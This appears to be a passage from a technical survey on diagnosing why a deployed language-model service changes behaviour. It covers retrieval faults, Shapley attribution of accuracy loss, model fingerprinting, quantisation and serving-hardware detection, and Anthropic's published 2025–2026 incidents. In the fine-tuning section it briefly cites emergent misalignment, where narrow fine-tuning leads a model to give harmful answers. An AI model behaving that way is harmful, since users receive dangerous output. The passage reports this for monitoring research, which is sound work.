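The accuracy gap between supplied and retrieved passages also has more than one cause. On biomedical questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 71% with the correct documents and 61% with a real search. Some of those 10 points come from passages the search missed. Others may come from irrelevant passages that distracted the model, and the simple formula for $r$ would count those points as search failures.

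The researchers then disturbed the questions, for instance by adding typing errors or needless detail. For each disturbance, they measured how closely the change in the full system's accuracy followed the change in the search results, and how closely it followed the change in the model's accuracy when it had the correct documents. These are the correlations for Llama 3.1 8B with one search method:

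| Disturbance | General: search | General: model | Biomedical: search | Biomedical: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless detail | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Formal tone | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguity | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Typing errors, 10% of words | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Typing errors, 25% of words | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

On general questions, the full system's performance mostly tracked that of the search. On biomedical questions it tracked the model's, except when the questions contained typing errors. This evidence is indirect because the researchers changed the questions, not the components. The correlations are also low, so neither component explains much of what happens to a single question. Still, the same disturbance clearly can act through different components on different topics. Before relying on the three sets, an operator should break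 the search on purpose in a test copy and see which sets' scores fall.

### Model changes that look like retrieval changes

The worked example depends on the model treating pasted and retrieved passages alike, and fine-tuning could change that. Suppose the provider trains the model to give less weight to text from a search tool, as a defence against planted instructions. The search would deliver the same passages as before, but the model would make less use of them while still relying on text in the customer's message. Supplied-passage accuracy would stay at 93% while index accuracy fell to 71%, as in a search failure.

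Systems sometimes fail to use passages they have. In pilot runs on CustomGPT.ai's product, Do Rosario and colleagues found that in a third of the failures, the retrieved text contained the right answer but the system declined to answer or answered wrongly. The observer can make the two conditions more alike by pasting in several passages, only one of them relevant, in the layout a search tool might use. But an outsider usually can't place text in the channel the real search uses, so some doubt remains.

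In products that search on every request, the observer can make the opposite error and blame the model for a change in retrieval. Gemini's product attached retrieved passages to nearly all of its answers, so the index can affect every set of questions. Suppose the observer pastes in the old returns policy, which gives 30 days, and the search adds the new page, which gives 60. If the model answers from the new page, the observer marks the answer wrong. A refreshed index could lower the supplied-passage score in this way, and irrelevant passages could lower the no-document score too. Scores would then fall on all three sets, which would look like a change in the model.

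An endpoint that serves the same model without retrieval, where one exists, is a useful control. If its answers to the no-document questions stay the same while the product's answers change, the model is probably not the cause. This inference relies on the operator accurately reporting which model the product uses.

### Agents that search more than once

Retrieval changes are harder to tell from model changes in agents, which use the results of one search to decide what to search for next. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, notes that as an agent rewrites its search queries, they can gradually move away from what the user asked. A new model may write different queries and so fetch different passages from the same index. Answers to the index questions would then get worse while answers to the supplied-passage questions would not, even though nobody had changed the index or the search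 software.

An agent can also keep a retrieval fault from affecting its answer by searching again. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) tested this in *When Failures Propagate*. They took questions that need three searches and that an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 had answered correctly. They corrupted the results of one search, for example by emptying them or adding a false claim, and let the agent continue. The agent still reached the right answer in 82% to 84% of runs, so an observer who counted wrong answers would have missed most of these faults.

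For the runs that failed, they tested whether a diagnostic method could tell which search they had corrupted:

| Method | First search (43 failures) | Second search (36) | Third search (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame the earliest search with too little of the answer in its results | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a language model to read the record | 26% | 25% | 43% |
| Repair one search at a time and keep the later ones | 51% | 25% | 48% |

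Guessing among three searches would be right about a third of the time. The method with the 91% result didn't really succeed either, because it blamed the first search in 96% of all failures. All the methods were also given the correct final answer, which an operator has for probes but not for customers' questions.

Repairing a search and letting the agent continue from there can misidentify the search that caused a failure. In a second experiment, Pothuru and colleagues changed a single fact in otherwise relevant documents. When the altered fact was in the second search, this method identified the right search in only 14% of 51 failures, compared with 59% for the method that keeps the later searches. It tries the first search first, and restarting the agent there also discards the corrupted second search. The answer is then often correct, so the method wrongly identifies the first search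 as the cause. Even a complete record of an agent's run is therefore weak evidence about where a fault began.

### What an operator can check directly

If an assistant searches only once, an operator can classify each failure by reading the retrieved passages. Do Rosario and colleagues attributed a failure to retrieval if the passages didn't contain the answer, and to generation if they did but the system didn't use it. They classified the remaining cases as errors by the grader.

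In *RAGExplorer*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this for two configurations at once and shows how questions move from one type of failure to another. This is useful because two versions with the same accuracy may fail in different ways. The tool gives each wrong answer one main cause by checking in a fixed order whether the system answered an unanswerable question, then whether the format was wrong, then retrieval. A reply with both a format error and a missing passage therefore counts as a format error. To test a suspected cause, the user can delete a passage and have the model answer again.

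These checks need a known right answer, which the operator lacks for live traffic. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe an audit that works without one. The researchers are at JPMorgan Chase, and the audit looks for relevant documents that a search missed:

1. A language model lists the topics in the assistant's answer and in the retrieved documents.
2. It writes five new questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing from the list.
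3. The assistant's own search tool looks for documents on those questions.
4. A judge decides whether each new document adds a topic. If any do, the audit adds them to the list and repeats, for up to three rounds.

The topics added in this way are the gaps. The list already includes topics that were in the retrieved documents but not in the answer, so the audit doesn't count a topic as a gap if the model that wrote the answer left it out. This separates search problems from problems with that model.

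The audit relies on language models, which can also drift. Joshi and colleagues therefore fix the model versions and measure how much the results vary when nothing changes. In three runs on the same 100 questions, the standard deviation was 0.47% of the mean for recall (the share of known relevant documents found), 1.46% for the gap rate and 5.04% for the number of gaps. They argue that if the models are fixed and a figure changes by clearly more than this, the cause must be in retrieval, such as a refreshed index or a new embedding model.

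The reasoning is sound, but the thresholds are less reliable than they appear. With only three runs, the estimated variation has roughly a one-in-five chance of being less than half the true figure. Recall, the steadiest measure, requires labelled documents, so it isn't available in production. The gap rate averaged 0.99 and 0.96 in the bank's two live systems, so it could hardly rise. (The paper defines the gap rate as the share of topics that are gaps, but only 77% of the topics in the first system came from the search for gaps, so the published figure must measure something else.) The number of gaps rose with a weaker search method, but only by about 1.5 times its normal variation. In live use, the audit would probably detect only a large deterioration.

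The operator needs a new baseline whenever one of the audit's models changes version, as with any judge. The audit cost $0.59 to $2.05 per question on the benchmarks, so it suits periodic checks better than continuous monitoring.

### Swapping components

An operator who still has the old components can measure their effects directly. Suppose the shop changed both its model and its index in October, and accuracy on its index questions fell from 88% to 70%. It runs the same questions on all four combinations:

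| | Old index | New index |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 88% | 80% |
| New model | 84% | 70% |

The new model lowers the score by 4 points with the old index and by 10 with the new one. The new index lowers it by 8 points with the old model and by 14 with the new one. Each effect depends on the other component, so neither has a single correct figure.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages over the orders in which the changes could have happened:

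$$\phi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(4 + 10) = 7, \qquad \phi_{\text{index}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(8 + 14) = 11$$

The shares add up to the full loss of 18 points. Made separately, the two changes cause losses of 4 and 8 points, or 12 in total. The other 6 points are lost only when both changes are present, and the Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two components. The interaction might arise if the new index returned longer passages and the new model performed poorly on long inputs.

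For any number of components $n$, the share of component $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $S$ runs over all groups of components that leave out $i$, $|S|$ is the number of components in the group, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy lost when the components in $S$ are new and the rest are old. The number of combinations to test is $2^n$. With a system prompt and a search method as well as the model and index, the shop would need 16.

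Earlier work developed this approach for other kinds of prediction. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in a model's performance among shifts in the data between two settings, and notes that some shifts do no harm or even help. *ShapShift* (2026) mentions a related method that separates covariate shift from concept shift. The closest parallel, from banking, is *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026), which divides the error in loan-loss forecasts among three models that predict defaults, the loss on each default and early repayment. It replaces actual outcomes with each model's estimates in every combination and averages the effects, so that each model's share doesn't depend on the order of replacement.

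Retrieval components probably interact a good deal. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports the gains from four improvements tested one at a time, such as a better embedding model and a different way of splitting documents. The best complete system achieved only 28% of the sum of those gains, apparently because some of the improvements do the same job. As the paper notes, this was not a controlled test, since the complete system did not combine exactly those four improvements. Still, it is a reason not to estimate the effect of several changes by adding up the effects of each one alone.

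### Reading the shares

With 200 questions per combination, the 95% interval is about 5 points either side of each share and 11 points either side of the interaction, if the answers are independent. The 6-point interaction could therefore be chance. The shop would need about 650 questions per combination to narrow the interaction's interval to 6 points either side. It should also run all four combinations over the same hours with the same scorer, so that traffic and judge drift affect them equally.

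To decide what to undo, the shop needs to know how much accuracy it would gain by undoing each change, which the Shapley shares don't measure. Starting from 70%, restoring the old index raises accuracy to 84%, a gain of 14 points, and restoring the old model raises it to 80%, a gain of 10.

Often one of the old components is no longer available. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can still test the new model with the old index and compare the result with September's recorded figure of 88%. It would calculate that the model change accounted for 4 points of the drop and the index change for 14. If the shop had instead kept the old model and overwritten the old index, it would calculate 8 points for the index and 10 for the model, and so attribute most of the same drop to the model instead of the index. With one combination missing, the shop can't separate the interaction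 from the individual effects, and should report which change it measured first.

### The records a swap needs

*When Knowledge Changes* describes a retrieval system as a retriever, a generator, a collection of documents and the settings of both parts. To rebuild an earlier version, the operator has to know the state of each one when the system gave its answers. For every probe, that means recording:

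- the model's name and any configuration identifier that the API returned
- the system prompt and sampling settings
- the version of the index, the embedding model, the passage length and the number of passages
- the search query, and the text and order of the passages that reached the model
- the answer, its score and the version of the scorer

Many monitoring logs contain much less. For each run, *MOSS* stores the judge's identity, the time, the average and median scores, and the alert rate. An operator can see from these fields that scores changed, but can't reconstruct the system that produced them.

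Because the shop stored September's passages, it can give them to the current model and get the "new model, old index" result without restoring the index. Testing the old model on the new passages is harder, because only the provider can keep that model available.

Stored passages aren't enough for an agent, since a different model would have searched for something else. The operator has to restart the agent from a saved point and let it continue. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this to find out whether one item in an agent's memory caused a harmful action. It runs the agent twice from the same point, changing only that item. Both runs share the model checkpoint, sampling rules, random seed, tool state and a snapshot of the environment. Because an agent's behaviour can still vary, it repeats each pair and takes a majority vote. A shop that uses a provider's API can save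 its own tools and documents, but it can't save the model's weights.

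## Recognising fine-tuning, prompt edits and serving changes

If the evidence points away from retrieval as the cause, the provider may have replaced, fine-tuned or quantised the model. Someone may also have edited a system prompt, or changed the sampling settings, the serving software or the chips. Each of these tends to change answers in its own way, and researchers can recognise some of them quite well in the laboratory. But most of their tests changed one thing at a time, whereas a real update may change several.

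### A different model

Asking a system what it is is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) reports that few models correctly stated their own name or origin, and that several named another company's model instead. The question is still useful because different models tend to give different wrong answers.

LLMmap identifies a model from its answers to eight queries. The researchers started with about 50 candidate queries, including questions about the model's maker and training data, harmful requests, ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. They looked for queries that different models answer differently, but that one model answers similarly whatever its system prompt and settings. They kept the eight that worked best together. An embedding model turns each query and answer into vectors, and a small neural network combines these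 to pick one of 42 model names.

The researchers trained the network by running each model in 75 simulated applications with varying system prompts and sampling settings. About a fifth of the applications also used retrieval or step-by-step reasoning. LLMmap identified the right model on new prompts and settings 95.3% of the time with eight queries and about 90% of the time with three. It needs only text and sample answers from every candidate model. It worked with several unknown factors at once, and few of the other methods have been tested that way.

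A second version of LLMmap turns the answers into a signature and looks for the nearest match in a database, so users can add new models without retraining the network. It was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added later. A further classifier can flag models that aren't in the database, with an accuracy of about 82%.

A shop that ran the test every week at 95.3% accuracy could get two or three wrong names a year from an unchanged assistant, if the errors were independent, so it should look for a new name that persists. A new safety filter could also make the tool less accurate, because refusals are among its best clues. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced refusals and answers that named a model or company with a fixed sentence, accuracy fell by more than half.

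Ordinary answers can identify a model too. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models and trained a classifier on most of them. Given a single answer from the rest, it identified the right model 97.1% of the time. Much of the evidence was in the word choice, since accuracy was still 88.9% with punctuation removed and the words shuffled. Accuracy was 73.1% with only the formatting, such as headings and bullet points.

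The classifier, which uses only text, was less accurate at telling related models apart. Its accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. A switch to a smaller model from the same family is therefore harder to identify than a switch to another company's model.

A classifier of this kind also has to attribute every answer to a model in its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An observer whose list of models is out of date could get a confident wrong answer in the same way.

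The relay test of Miao and colleagues has a similar limit, because it looks for the best match among candidate models. They acknowledge that their mismatch test cannot distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tools or other serving changes. They did not simulate identification with an edited prompt, so their results don't show how often an edit would lead the method to name the wrong model.

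### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task often changes answers on unrelated subjects. In the best-known example, emergent misalignment, training a model to write insecure code makes it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The experiments of Gao, Richter, Helm and their colleagues, already mentioned, all showed milder changes on subjects outside the training data. An observer should therefore expect a small shift on most subjects and a larger one on some, but won't know in advance which subjects will shift more.

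Model identification gives mixed results on modified models. Light fine-tuning may leave a model's apparent identity unchanged. LLMmap was least accurate on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, at about 85%, mainly because it confused that model with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version. But when *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to match 22 models with their parent models, its first choice was right for only five, and the right parent was among its top three for 11.

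Heavier fine-tuning can make one model look like another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no chat training, on the same set of ChatGPT conversations. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model, one on Llama's answers and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

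A large enough fine-tune can look like a replacement. These experiments used only text and changed only the training data. Teaching a base model to chat is also a much bigger change than most routine updates, so the results show an extreme case of fine-tuning.

### Describing the difference in words

A description of how the answers have changed can suggest what to investigate next. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of producing such a description from text alone.

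The simpler way is to count words and pairs of words, giving more weight to those that appear in few answers, and to train a linear classifier on the counts. The classifier was right 85.5% of the time for the five chat models, and its largest weights show which phrases are typical of each, such as "certainly" and "overall" for ChatGPT and "according to" and "based on" for Claude. A shop could train the same kind of classifier on its September and October answers to see which phrases had become more or less common.

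The other method uses a language model as a judge, which reads two models' answers to the same prompt and describes how they differ in tone, content and other respects. After many such pairs, it condenses its notes into a short list. Its summary for ChatGPT and Claude was that ChatGPT gave detailed, heavily formatted answers and Claude gave shorter, more direct ones. The researchers also cite VibeCheck, a 2025 method that looks for differences in traits such as formality and friendliness.

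Sun and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the judge's descriptions were, or try them on a model before and after fine-tuning. A judge asked for differences will probably report some even if there are none. The shop should also give the judge two batches of September answers, without saying that they came from the same system. It can then test a description by having a second judge use it to sort new answers into September and October. If the second judge is right only about half the time, the description doesn't help tell the two months apart.

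Even an accurate description of a change in outputs seldom identifies the cause. "Replies are shorter and more formal" could describe a fine-tuned model or one with a new line in its system prompt.

### An edited system prompt

Suppose an assistant starts answering every question in one sentence. The provider may have fine-tuned the model on short replies, or someone may have added "Answer in one sentence" to the prompt. If the two changes produce the same output distribution, no test of the answers can tell them apart. Helm and colleagues made 550 systems by varying one sentence in the prompt, and the systems formed two distinct groups, as two fine-tuned versions might have done.

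In practice the two causes probably differ somewhat. A prompt edit should mostly affect what the new instruction covers, such as length, tone or refusals, and leave the model's other habits alone. LLMmap's results support this, since it recognised models under system prompts that weren't in its training data. Sun and colleagues also tested four models with instructions to keep answers under 100 words or to use plain text. Classification accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% with the length limit and 91.4% with plain text. They apparently trained new classifiers on the restricted answers, so these results show that the models remained distinguishable, but not that a classifier trained before a prompt edit would still work after it.

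The effects also vary by model. In the relay tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every audit under some of the large prompt changes and failed every audit under most of the others. A prompt edit can therefore leave a probe's answers unchanged or change them as much as a new model would.

If an observer knows which model the shop's assistant uses, and the provider also sells direct access to it, the observer can use that access as a control. They send the model the same questions, with their own fixed system prompt, before and after the change. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is probably in the shop's part of the system, such as its prompt, settings or filters. If the direct answers change too, the cause is probably at the provider.

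The observer can then add possible new instructions to the direct requests and see whether any reproduces the assistant's new behaviour. A match shows that such an edit could explain the change, but not that anyone made it. None of the studies described so far tested whether outputs alone can distinguish a prompt edit from fine-tuning, or measured how well this control works.

### Quantisation, sampling settings and chat templates

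Some changes are easier to recognise from the probabilities of every possible next token. *servseal*, a free software tool, stores a compressed version of these probabilities at 1,500 points in a set of texts and compares them later. It measures the change at each point with the Hellinger distance:

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\,q_i}}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the old and new probabilities of token $i$. The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the old and new distributions have no tokens in common. The tool also records how often the most likely token stays the same. Its developer published these results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019:

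| Change | Average distance | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 100% |
| Temperature from 1 to 1.05 | 0.043 | 100% |
| Top-p filter at 0.95 | 0.154 | 100% |
| 16-bit weights | 0.035 | 96.1% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.168 | 77.3% |
| A smaller, distilled model | 0.272 | 62.8% |
| Wrong chat template | 0.907 | 3.7% |

A top-p filter keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, here 95%, and drops the rest. If it drops a share $r$ of the probability, the distance is $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{1-r}}$, which is at most 0.16 for this filter. The filter always keeps the top token, so a test at temperature 0 would show no change.

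In theory, an observer with only text could also recognise these sampling changes. The formula for turning scores into probabilities gives

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

so a new temperature multiplies this logarithm by the same factor for every pair of tokens, on every question. A top-p filter leaves the ratios between the surviving tokens unchanged. Suppose the assistant answers the boots question with a single token, "14", "30" or "60":

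| Setting | "14" | "30" | "60" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 80.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| Temperature 0.8 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 84.2% | 15.8% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature to 0.8 multiplies every log ratio by 1.25. The filter removes "60" and keeps the ratio of "14" to "30" at 80 to 15. Fine-tuning would usually change the ratios by different factors on different questions. This reasoning follows from the formula, but none of these studies tested it as a way to find a cause. Estimating the rarer probabilities would also take many answers.

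A single answer reveals very little about sampling. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell two sampling methods apart, accuracy was at most 59.6%, against 50% for guessing. For distinguishing five temperatures, it was 37.9%, against 20% for guessing. Pooling answers works much better. In simulations with GPT-2, *servseal* needed 5,000 one-token replies to detect the tested temperature change or top-p filter every time, with false alarms in 5% of tests. But this version of the test requires stored probabilities from a trusted copy, and it detects a change without identifying the cause.

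A chat template is the fixed pattern that marks which parts of the model's input come from the user, the system prompt and the model. In the GPT-2 test, the wrong template changed the top token almost everywhere. Such a large change would be easy to recognise, but GPT-2 had no chat training, so the test is weak evidence about current models, where a small template error could have a much milder effect.

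Quantisation is harder to recognise because it can look like ordinary noise. With 16-bit weights, GPT-2's top token changed at only about one position in 25, and the model predicted the texts as well as before. In its output, such a change would mainly alter answers to questions where two tokens were nearly tied, as rounding noise also does.

Repeating the probes helps to distinguish random variation from a lasting change. Suppose 40 of 200 answers differ from the baseline on Monday, and another 40 on Tuesday. If the differences fell at random, about eight questions would differ on both days, or more if the model's top answers to a few questions are always nearly tied. An overlap of 35 would suggest a lasting change, but it wouldn't show whether the provider had quantised the model or moved it to a new chip.

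According to the tool's documentation, quantisation and replacement by a smaller related model can also look alike, even when every token's probability is available. The tool's results are unreviewed, come mainly from one old model and cover one change at a time.

An observer with log probabilities and a copy of the model can give a more precise answer. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used a classifier to identify which of four number formats a model was using, with more than 99.5% accuracy for each of three language models. When they trained the classifier on some models and tested it on others, accuracy ranged from 22.7% to 60.3%, where guessing gives 25%. The traces of quantisation evidently vary so much between models that the observer needs a copy of the one being monitored.

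### Chips and serving software

The same traces of rounding can identify the hardware. Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to produce random words, so that many tokens had similar probabilities. They split each returned log probability into its stored sign, exponent and fraction, and trained a classifier on these parts. The classifier chose among 18 combinations of three chips, two number formats and three versions of the software for one step of the calculation. With 256 requests, it was right 83.9% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

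Another test used responses collected through an API from rented servers. Accuracy over 16 combinations was 99.1%. The method requires log probabilities and a copy of the model on every candidate system. It couldn't tell some similar chips apart, or different versions of Nvidia's CUDA software on the same chip. Batch size also affected the results, so an observer would need separate reference data for each common batch size.

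Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, did something similar with text alone. They used four kinds of prompt, each meant to exercise a different part of the serving process:

- finding a string of rare characters in a text
- answering a yes-or-no question
- finding a number in a very long text
- repeating a sentence 100 times

Yes-or-no questions can reveal a change in the chip or software running a model. When a Qwen model was asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the probability of "Yes" was 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the chip and software. At temperature 0, the model would answer "No" on the system with 38% and "Yes" on the one with 56%.

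They built 30 systems from four serving engines (the programs that run the model and manage its queries), six versions of the attention software, which handles one central step of the calculation, and three chips. These are the average accuracies over three small models, with 50 answers per prompt when the temperature was above 0:

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
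| Serving engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| Chip | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

The perfect scores came from an easy test. The training data included every system in the test, and at temperature 0 the classifier only had to match answers it had already seen. When the temperature was different than in training, accuracy at identifying the engine fell to between 38% and 49%. With an unfamiliar batch size, accuracy ranged from 68% to 99%, depending on the model and component.

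The method mixes several serving components, which is more realistic than changing only the chip. But it assumes the observer knows the model and its system prompt. If a provider fine-tuned the model and changed the chip in the same week, the reference answers would no longer apply. Wimbauer and colleagues didn't test that case.

An observer also needs a reference system for each combination of components. Pape and colleagues counted 200 inference engines and services, including 51 managed platforms, all of which are proprietary. Wimbauer and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work at all on the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

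### Other providers and open-weight copies as controls

When several providers serve the same model, an observer can compare them without knowing what hardware they use. Leshin and colleagues calculate how far each provider's answers are from the pooled answers of all the others, then divide each distance by the median distance. A provider with a score of 2 is twice as far from the rest as the typical provider.

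Suppose four providers serve one open-weight model, and one provider's score rises from 1 to 4 while the other three providers' answers stay the same. The published weights can't have changed by themselves, so the cause is probably something this provider did, such as quantising the model or changing its software. If all four providers' answers change on the same day, the observer should first check the measuring equipment, especially the embedding model. The providers may also have moved to a new release of the model. In that case the score might not reflect the change, because it measures only how a provider differs from the others.

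If a closed model is sold through two cloud services, a change in outputs at only one suggests a serving change, and a change at both suggests new weights. The services may install an update on different days, which weakens this evidence. The comparison fails if one service forwards its queries to the other.

An observer with an open-weight copy of the model can test possible causes more directly. They can quantise the copy, change its temperature, give it a new system prompt or fine-tune it, and check which version's answers best match the live system's. The altered copies in the TinyChange benchmark could be a starting point, although they were designed to test detection, not to identify causes. The observer should also try pairs of changes, because a new prompt and lighter quantisation together may match the answers better than either alone. As with model identification, the best match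 may still be wrong if the real cause isn't among the candidates.

| Cause | Expected pattern | Best control | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | Identification gives a new name that persists | Sample answers from every likely model | Strong for known models, from text alone and under mixed conditions; weaker for new or closely related ones |
| Fine-tuning | Small shifts on most topics and larger ones on some | The earlier version, at a provider that still serves it | Good for detection; no test here separated it from a prompt edit |
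| Quantisation | The same nearly tied answers change every time | An open-weight copy in several number formats | Strong with log probabilities and a copy of the model; poor without the copy |
| System-prompt edit | Tone, length or refusals change, but the model's other habits remain | The same model with the observer's own prompt | Indirect; no test here of the control itself |
| Sampling settings | The favourite answer stays, while rarer ones become more or less common or disappear | An open-weight copy at several settings | Good for detection from pooled answers; unreviewed tests on small models for naming the cause |
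| Chat template | Abrupt changes on nearly every question | An open-weight copy with the right and wrong templates | Weak: one unreviewed test on GPT-2 |
| Chip or serving software | Nearly tied answers change, much as with quantisation | The same weights at other providers, or reference systems | Strong at temperature 0 if the observer knows the model and prompt; weaker with sampling; may be impossible for private systems |

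## Changes in live services whose causes became known

In a laboratory test, researchers make the change themselves, so they know what their method should find. When a live service changes, usually only the provider knows the cause. But several companies have published accounts of changes that went wrong, and researchers can use these to check what outside measurement would have shown.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs in 2025

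In early August 2025, some customers complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company couldn't at first distinguish these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent, and found three bugs in the way it served its models:

| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Fixed |
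|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | From 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Servers sometimes gave a high probability to absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply | 2 September |
| Lost top token | 25 or 26 August | The software that selects tokens sometimes dropped the most likely one | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

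Customers learned the causes on 17 September, six weeks after the misrouting began. Anthropic published the postmortem that day and closed the incident on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025).

Anthropic's own checks had missed the bugs. The company runs benchmarks and tries new software on a small group of users first. It says that its evaluations were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

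An exact check would have suited the corrupted output, because a short program can look for Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions. Anthropic has since added a test of this kind. Methods that use only one token of output would have been a poor choice. If the fault affected one token in 10,000 (a made-up figure, since Anthropic doesn't give one), it would appear in 0.01% of one-token replies and about 10% of 1,000-token replies.

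To detect the bug that dropped the most likely token, an observer would have needed questions with one nearly certain answer, such as "What is 17 × 23?", because losing that token makes the reply visibly wrong. Border inputs, where two words are tied, would have been less useful, because when the software drops one word, the other appears, as it would half the time anyway. The bug also depended on the batch size, so the same question could get a right answer on one request and a wrong one on the next. The observer would therefore have had to repeat the questions at different times of day.

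Comparing platforms would have helped identify the cause. The corrupted output and the lost top token didn't affect Claude on Amazon's or Google's cloud services. An observer who compared each service's outputs with its earlier ones could have seen a change only at Anthropic's API, and correctly suspected the serving software instead of the weights. None of the surveys described so far made this comparison at the time. The logprob survey by Chauvin and colleagues was running in August 2025, but its ten providers didn't include Anthropic.

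### What 50 probes would have found

The misrouting bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change at Anthropic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the affected share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests, and each request has the same independent chance of meeting it, then $n$ probes all miss it with probability

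$$(1-f)^n$$

The probability that 50 probes would all have missed the fault was $0.992^{50} \approx 0.67$ at the initial rate in early August and $0.84^{50} \approx 0.0002$ at the peak in the worst hour. At the initial rate, an observer would have needed about 373 probes for a 95% chance of encountering the fault at least once.

A probe could reach a misconfigured server without revealing the fault, because many misrouted answers probably looked normal. If one in five misrouted answers was visibly wrong, the chance that 50 probes would have shown no visible error was 92% at the initial misrouting rate and 20% at the peak.

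Tests that compare whole distributions have more trouble with partial faults. Let $P$ be the output distribution of the healthy servers and $R$ that of the misconfigured ones. The observer sees the mixture $Q = (1-f)P + fR$, and the energy distance from the old baseline is

$$E(P,Q) = f^2\,E(P,R)$$

The formula given for the Hamming test measures squared MMD, which is proportional to the square of the share of requests misrouted. In early August, when that share was 0.8%, the squared MMD would have been 1/15,625 of what it would be if every request were misrouted. At the 16% peak, it would have been about 1/39. One of Stability Monitor's 800-request fingerprints would have contained about six misrouted answers in early August, and their effect would almost certainly have been lost in the sampling noise. At the peak, it would have contained about 128. Whether that was enough to detect depends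 on how much the misrouted answers differed from normal ones, which Anthropic doesn't report.

A B3IT check uses only 15 requests, so at the peak about two of them would have gone to the wrong servers. That is usually too few to raise the average distance above 0.5. Counting failures on questions that the healthy system always gets right works better for a rare fault, because even a single failure is informative.

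### When requests stay on one server

These calculations assume that the service routes every probe separately. Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Anthropic doesn't say in the postmortem whether this applied only within a conversation or also to new conversations from the same customer.

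In the extreme case, all 50 probes go wherever the first one went. The observer then has one chance of meeting the fault instead of 50. If the probes fall into $g$ groups, and the service makes one routing decision for each, the probability of missing the fault is $(1-f)^g$:

| Separate routing decisions for 50 probes | Missed at 0.8% | Missed at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 92% | 17% |
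| 1 | 99.2% | 84% |

The observer needs to spread probes across new conversations, several accounts and different times, since sending more through the same connection wouldn't help. Even this helps only if it leads to new routing decisions.

Sticky routing also makes a partial fault look complete to the people it affects. An observer whose probes all reached a misconfigured server might report that Sonnet 4 had changed for everyone, while another whose probes all missed it might report no change. A permutation test could make both observers very confident, because it treats 50 answers from one server as 50 independent observations.

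Customers' complaints were contradictory. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, while others noticed nothing unusual. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

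In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so any method that probes the API should have found nothing, and an observer would have had to test Claude Code itself.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. Some users had found the high setting so slow that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product, but most users kept the new default, and some said Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

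A probe that used the default effort setting would have shown this change as most customers experienced it. However, researchers normally fix every setting they can, and a probe that always requested high effort would have shown no difference. Faster replies would have been the clearest sign, because Anthropic's tests had found much shorter waits and only slightly worse results at medium effort.

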